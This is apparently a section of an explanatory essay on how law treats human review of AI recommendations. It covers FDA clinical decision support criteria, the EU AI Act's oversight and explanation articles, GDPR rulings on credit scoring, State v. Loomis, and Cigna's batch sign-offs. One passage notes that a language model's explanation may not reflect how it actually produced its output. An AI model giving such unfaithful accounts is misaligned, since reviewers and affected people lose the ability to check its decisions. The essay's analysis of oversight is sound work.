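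Some decisions have no correct answer to check against. Whether a chatbot should help with a legal but cruel prank depends on what people value, so it makes little sense to say that the AI is right 95% of the time. This is also an argument, and it doesn't imply that any particular reviewer knows what other people want. When Shi and colleagues asked which of two replies a user had preferred, Sonnet matched the user's choice on 53.4% of the test items, and the human vote matched it on 46.1%, though neither Sonnet nor the human voters saw the earlier conversation.

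Accountability is the argument for human review that depends least on accuracy. A traveler whose claim the insurer refuses may want a person who can explain the refusal, hear an objection and change the decision. Experiments on error rates can't show whether the traveler is entitled to that. But accountability justifies human review only if the claims handler has examined the evidence. A handler who approved the refusal because the AI is usually right can't explain why it is right about this traveler.

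## What the law requires a reviewer to be able to check

Some laws treat a machine's recommendation differently depending on whether a person can examine the basis for it. In the United States, this can determine whether clinical software counts as a medical device. In the European Union, it affects whether a lender may reject an applicant because of a score, and what the applicant can find out about it. None of the rules below specifies what share of errors reviewers must catch.

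### Clinical software that escapes regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software that helps diagnose and treat patients as medical devices. In December 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports a health professional's decision. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

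1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, lab results and clinical guidelines.
3. It offers recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

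Criterion 1 rules out much of the medical AI in the experiments on reviewers. Software that marks tumors on a scan is a device no matter how clearly it shows its evidence. Criterion 4 matters for software that works from text and numbers, such as a program that suggests follow-up tests based on a radiologist's written report.

Criterion 4 also concerns what the software is for, not how doctors use it, so a program can meet the criterion even in a hospital where nobody ever opens the evidence.

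### What the FDA asks software makers to show

FDA recommends that makers provide four kinds of information to meet Criterion 4. The first is the software's purpose and its intended users and patients. The second is the data it needs about a patient, and why those data matter. The third is a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested it, including the studies behind it and its results in different groups of patients. The fourth is information about the particular patient, including any data that are missing or corrupted. Makers can put the first three in the software's documentation, but the fourth belongs in the output.

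The agency's examples show how much detail it expects. One program ranks approved treatments for depression by comparing a patient's record with results from a database of clinical studies. It shows doctors which parts of the record it uses, and the decision isn't urgent. It still fails Criterion 4, because doctors can't read the full study reports and the program doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

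Another program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails because doctors can't tell which data it uses from the patient's record, whether its results would hold for their own patients, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A program that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it names the practice guidelines it follows, describes how the patient's details match their criteria, and indicates whether any expected data are missing.

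The FDA therefore asks for something close to cited evidence and a rationale, but much of the information it asks for describes the software in general. A doctor who knows where the training cases came from can judge whether to trust the program for patients like theirs, but not whether it has misread a particular patient's record.

The guidance also doesn't ask makers to withhold the recommendation, although showing a verdict with its evidence and rationale lowered the catch rate in Jain and colleagues' experiment. A maker could probably show only the evidence, because FDA accepts software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines, provided it meets the other criteria.

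An FDA official said in a March 2026 town hall, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software built on a language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables independent review. The guidance recommends helping doctors understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. But a language model's explanation may not reflect how it actually produced its output, and the FDA has not proposed a test for whether it does.

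### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA uses "automation bias" to cover both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency expects more of this bias in urgent situations, when people have too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails Criterion 4, even if it displays all the information a reviewer could want.

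For example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can avoid FDA oversight, but one that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours cannot. The agency would also leave alone a program that recommends a course of care for chronic back pain, but not one that does so for back pain after an accident. There is no fixed cutoff in hours. At the FDA town hall, the official said some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still meet the criterion, and that use in intensive care doesn't by itself make software a device.

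The experiments give this approach some support, since a 10-second countdown led pathologists to give an AI's estimates more weight. But the rule only determines which software the FDA oversees, and doesn't give emergency room doctors more time.

The agency removed urgency from Criterion 3 when it revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, so urgency now counts only under Criterion 4. It reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete leftover references to urgency under Criterion 3.

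The January revision also relaxed the FDA's treatment of software that gives a single answer. Such software still fails Criterion 3, which covers lists of options, because a specific diagnosis or treatment directs the doctor's judgment. But the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic. The FDA said at its town hall that a single risk score can also qualify. This software is still legally a device, so the agency could resume enforcing the rules without a new act of Congress.

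The previous guidance, from 2022, linked single answers to automation bias. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the agency thought people might be more likely to accept an answer without considering other information if it was the only one offered than if it was part of a list. The 2026 version drops this argument. Offering several answers reduced over-reliance in some studies but not in others, so the experiments don't clearly show that the FDA was wrong to drop it. However, a doctor who sees only one antibiotic has to remember the alternatives unaided, and an option that is usually the only appropriate one may be wrong for a patient with an unusual allergy.

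### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are listed in Annex III, which includes AI for judging whether people can repay loans or qualify for public benefits. Annex III covers insurance only where an AI assesses risk or sets prices for life and health policies, so it would not cover an AI that recommends refusing a travel insurance claim.

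Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organization using it (the deployer) to interpret its output. The provider must state how accurate the system is, what circumstances could reduce that accuracy, and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The provider must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable," so this requirement doesn't automatically exclude systems that lack that ability.

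*Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness does little to protect against that bias if the screen gives reviewers nothing to check. For example, a bank could train its loan officers on automation bias and let them overrule the AI, but show them only a score. Article 14 doesn't mention cited evidence, so regulators and courts would have to decide whether those officers can oversee the system "effectively," as the article requires.

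For systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a database, the article specifically requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each of them would catch 70% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will catch 91% between them. But if both have seen the system's answer first, they may make the same mistakes, and in the worst case the figure stays at 70%. The EU or a member state can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

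Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the systems in Annex III and until August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. One reason was a delay in the technical standards that are supposed to help companies comply. Such standards could eventually specify what a reviewer should see.

Many existing systems will remain exempt after those dates. If a provider has already sold one unit of a system, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The European Union also weakened a duty to train staff who work with AI. Organizations must still support these employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches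 a particular level.

### When a score is itself the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions significantly affect them. The right has exceptions, for example when the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

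Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organization can't avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing just by having an employee approve every result. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines come closest, among the official texts discussed here, to requiring that reviewers actually examine the evidence.

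The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related problem in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, saying the details were trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

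The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice was also concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

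The ruling makes the influence of a score legally important, but that influence is hard to measure. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its loan officers may be following the scores, or they may be finding good reasons to refuse in the files. To find out, the bank could have officers judge a sample of these applications without seeing the scores. If they still refuse 95 in 100, the score makes little difference to the refusals, but if they refuse only 60, it causes many of them.

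This gives lenders a legal reason to consider an evidence-only display, although the ruling doesn't require one. Officers who decide from repayment records without seeing or inferring the score can hardly draw strongly on it.

### Explaining the decision to the person it affects

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

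The Court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. The company could meet this requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

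The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. The lender whose AI refuses people because of their neighborhood could not comply by citing an applicant's late payment. If the AI would approve the loan with a different address, the lender has to disclose that the address affected the decision.

The ruling protects the applicant, not the reviewer, but a lender that can explain how different facts would have changed the result could show its loan officers the same information. They are in a better position to notice that the address should not matter.

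Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made by people. A person can ask a deployer for an explanation if the deployer relied on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank might satisfy this by saying that an officer considered an AI's score together with the applicant's income and debts. That would tell the applicant less than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, because it doesn't explain how the AI arrived at the score.

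BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, campaigned for the right to an explanation. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, is more skeptical and argues that the right may add little in practice to the equivalent one in the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so it matters most when a person has made a real decision with an AI's help.

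The starting date of this right is unclear in practice. The European Union postponed some provisions but not Article 86, so the general date of August 2, 2026 seems to apply. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today might therefore struggle to show that it covers the lender's AI.

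### The warning in State v. Loomis

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores whose calculation is secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. The judge had seen a report with COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. Loomis argued that the sentence was unfair because the company behind COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed the information, so nobody could challenge the scores' accuracy.

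The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information that went into the scores, which came from public records and his own answers to questions. He could not, however, check how the scores were derived from that evidence.

The court also required a written warning in any report that gives a judge COMPAS scores. The warning must state that:

- the company has kept its method secret;
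- the scores rely on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population;
- the tool's developers did not design it for sentencing.

These disclosures cover what a judge doesn't know. In an experiment with online participants, a disclaimer based partly on this wording did not measurably change accuracy.

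The court's limits on how judges use the scores are more demanding. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give reasons other than the scores that independently support the sentence. This makes the judge look beyond the score. But a judge who has already seen "high risk" can find reasons for a severe sentence, much as an AI can find quotations for a verdict it has already reached.

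### Time to review and the missing catch rate

Even a complete record is useless to a reviewer who has no time to read it. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims for treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those covered for the diagnosis, and doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI.

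At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At 33 seconds each, the average time for a correct judgment from retrieved paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' experiment, they would take 2,750 hours. The tasks are too different for this to be a good estimate of the time Cigna's doctors would have needed, but it shows how much time an organization can save by having reviewers sign off on decisions without reviewing them.

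The table compares what the rules require.

| Rule | What must be available | Time for review | Measurement of reviewers' catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's Criterion 4 | The basis of the recommendation, for the health professional | Excludes urgent uses, but sets no minimum | Not required, though makers may need usability tests |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Information for interpreting the output and the power to override it | Not mentioned | Not required |
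| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the decision, for the affected person | Not mentioned | Not required |
| GDPR, as interpreted in the two rulings | An explanation of how the system used the person's data, for that person | No minimum | Not required |
| *State v. Loomis* | A written warning and independent reasons for the sentence | Not mentioned | Not required |

The FDA gives the most attention to time, but it considers the software's intended use rather than the user's working day. In its examples of acceptable software, it assumes that doctors will have "sufficient time and training." Article 26 of the AI Act, which will apply from the same dates as Article 14, requires deployers to give human overseers the "necessary support." A regulator could interpret this to include time, but this isn't explicit in the article.

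The FDA also comes closest to requiring a test of reviewers. It notes that makers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets Criterion 4, and it can ask for the results if it doubts that the software qualifies. But at the town hall, the FDA official said the agency has no specific recommendations for this testing. A maker could plant wrong recommendations and count how many doctors caught, which would show whether independent review works. It could also just ask doctors whether they understood the screen, which would not show that.

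Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to report the AI's accuracy, but not the accuracy of the people who use it. A provider could measure in its own laboratory how often reviewers catch the AI's errors, though it would not know how many files a bank gives each officer in a day. The bank knows this and could measure how often its officers catch errors by planting some among its real cases, but neither Article 13 nor Article 14 expressly requires it to.
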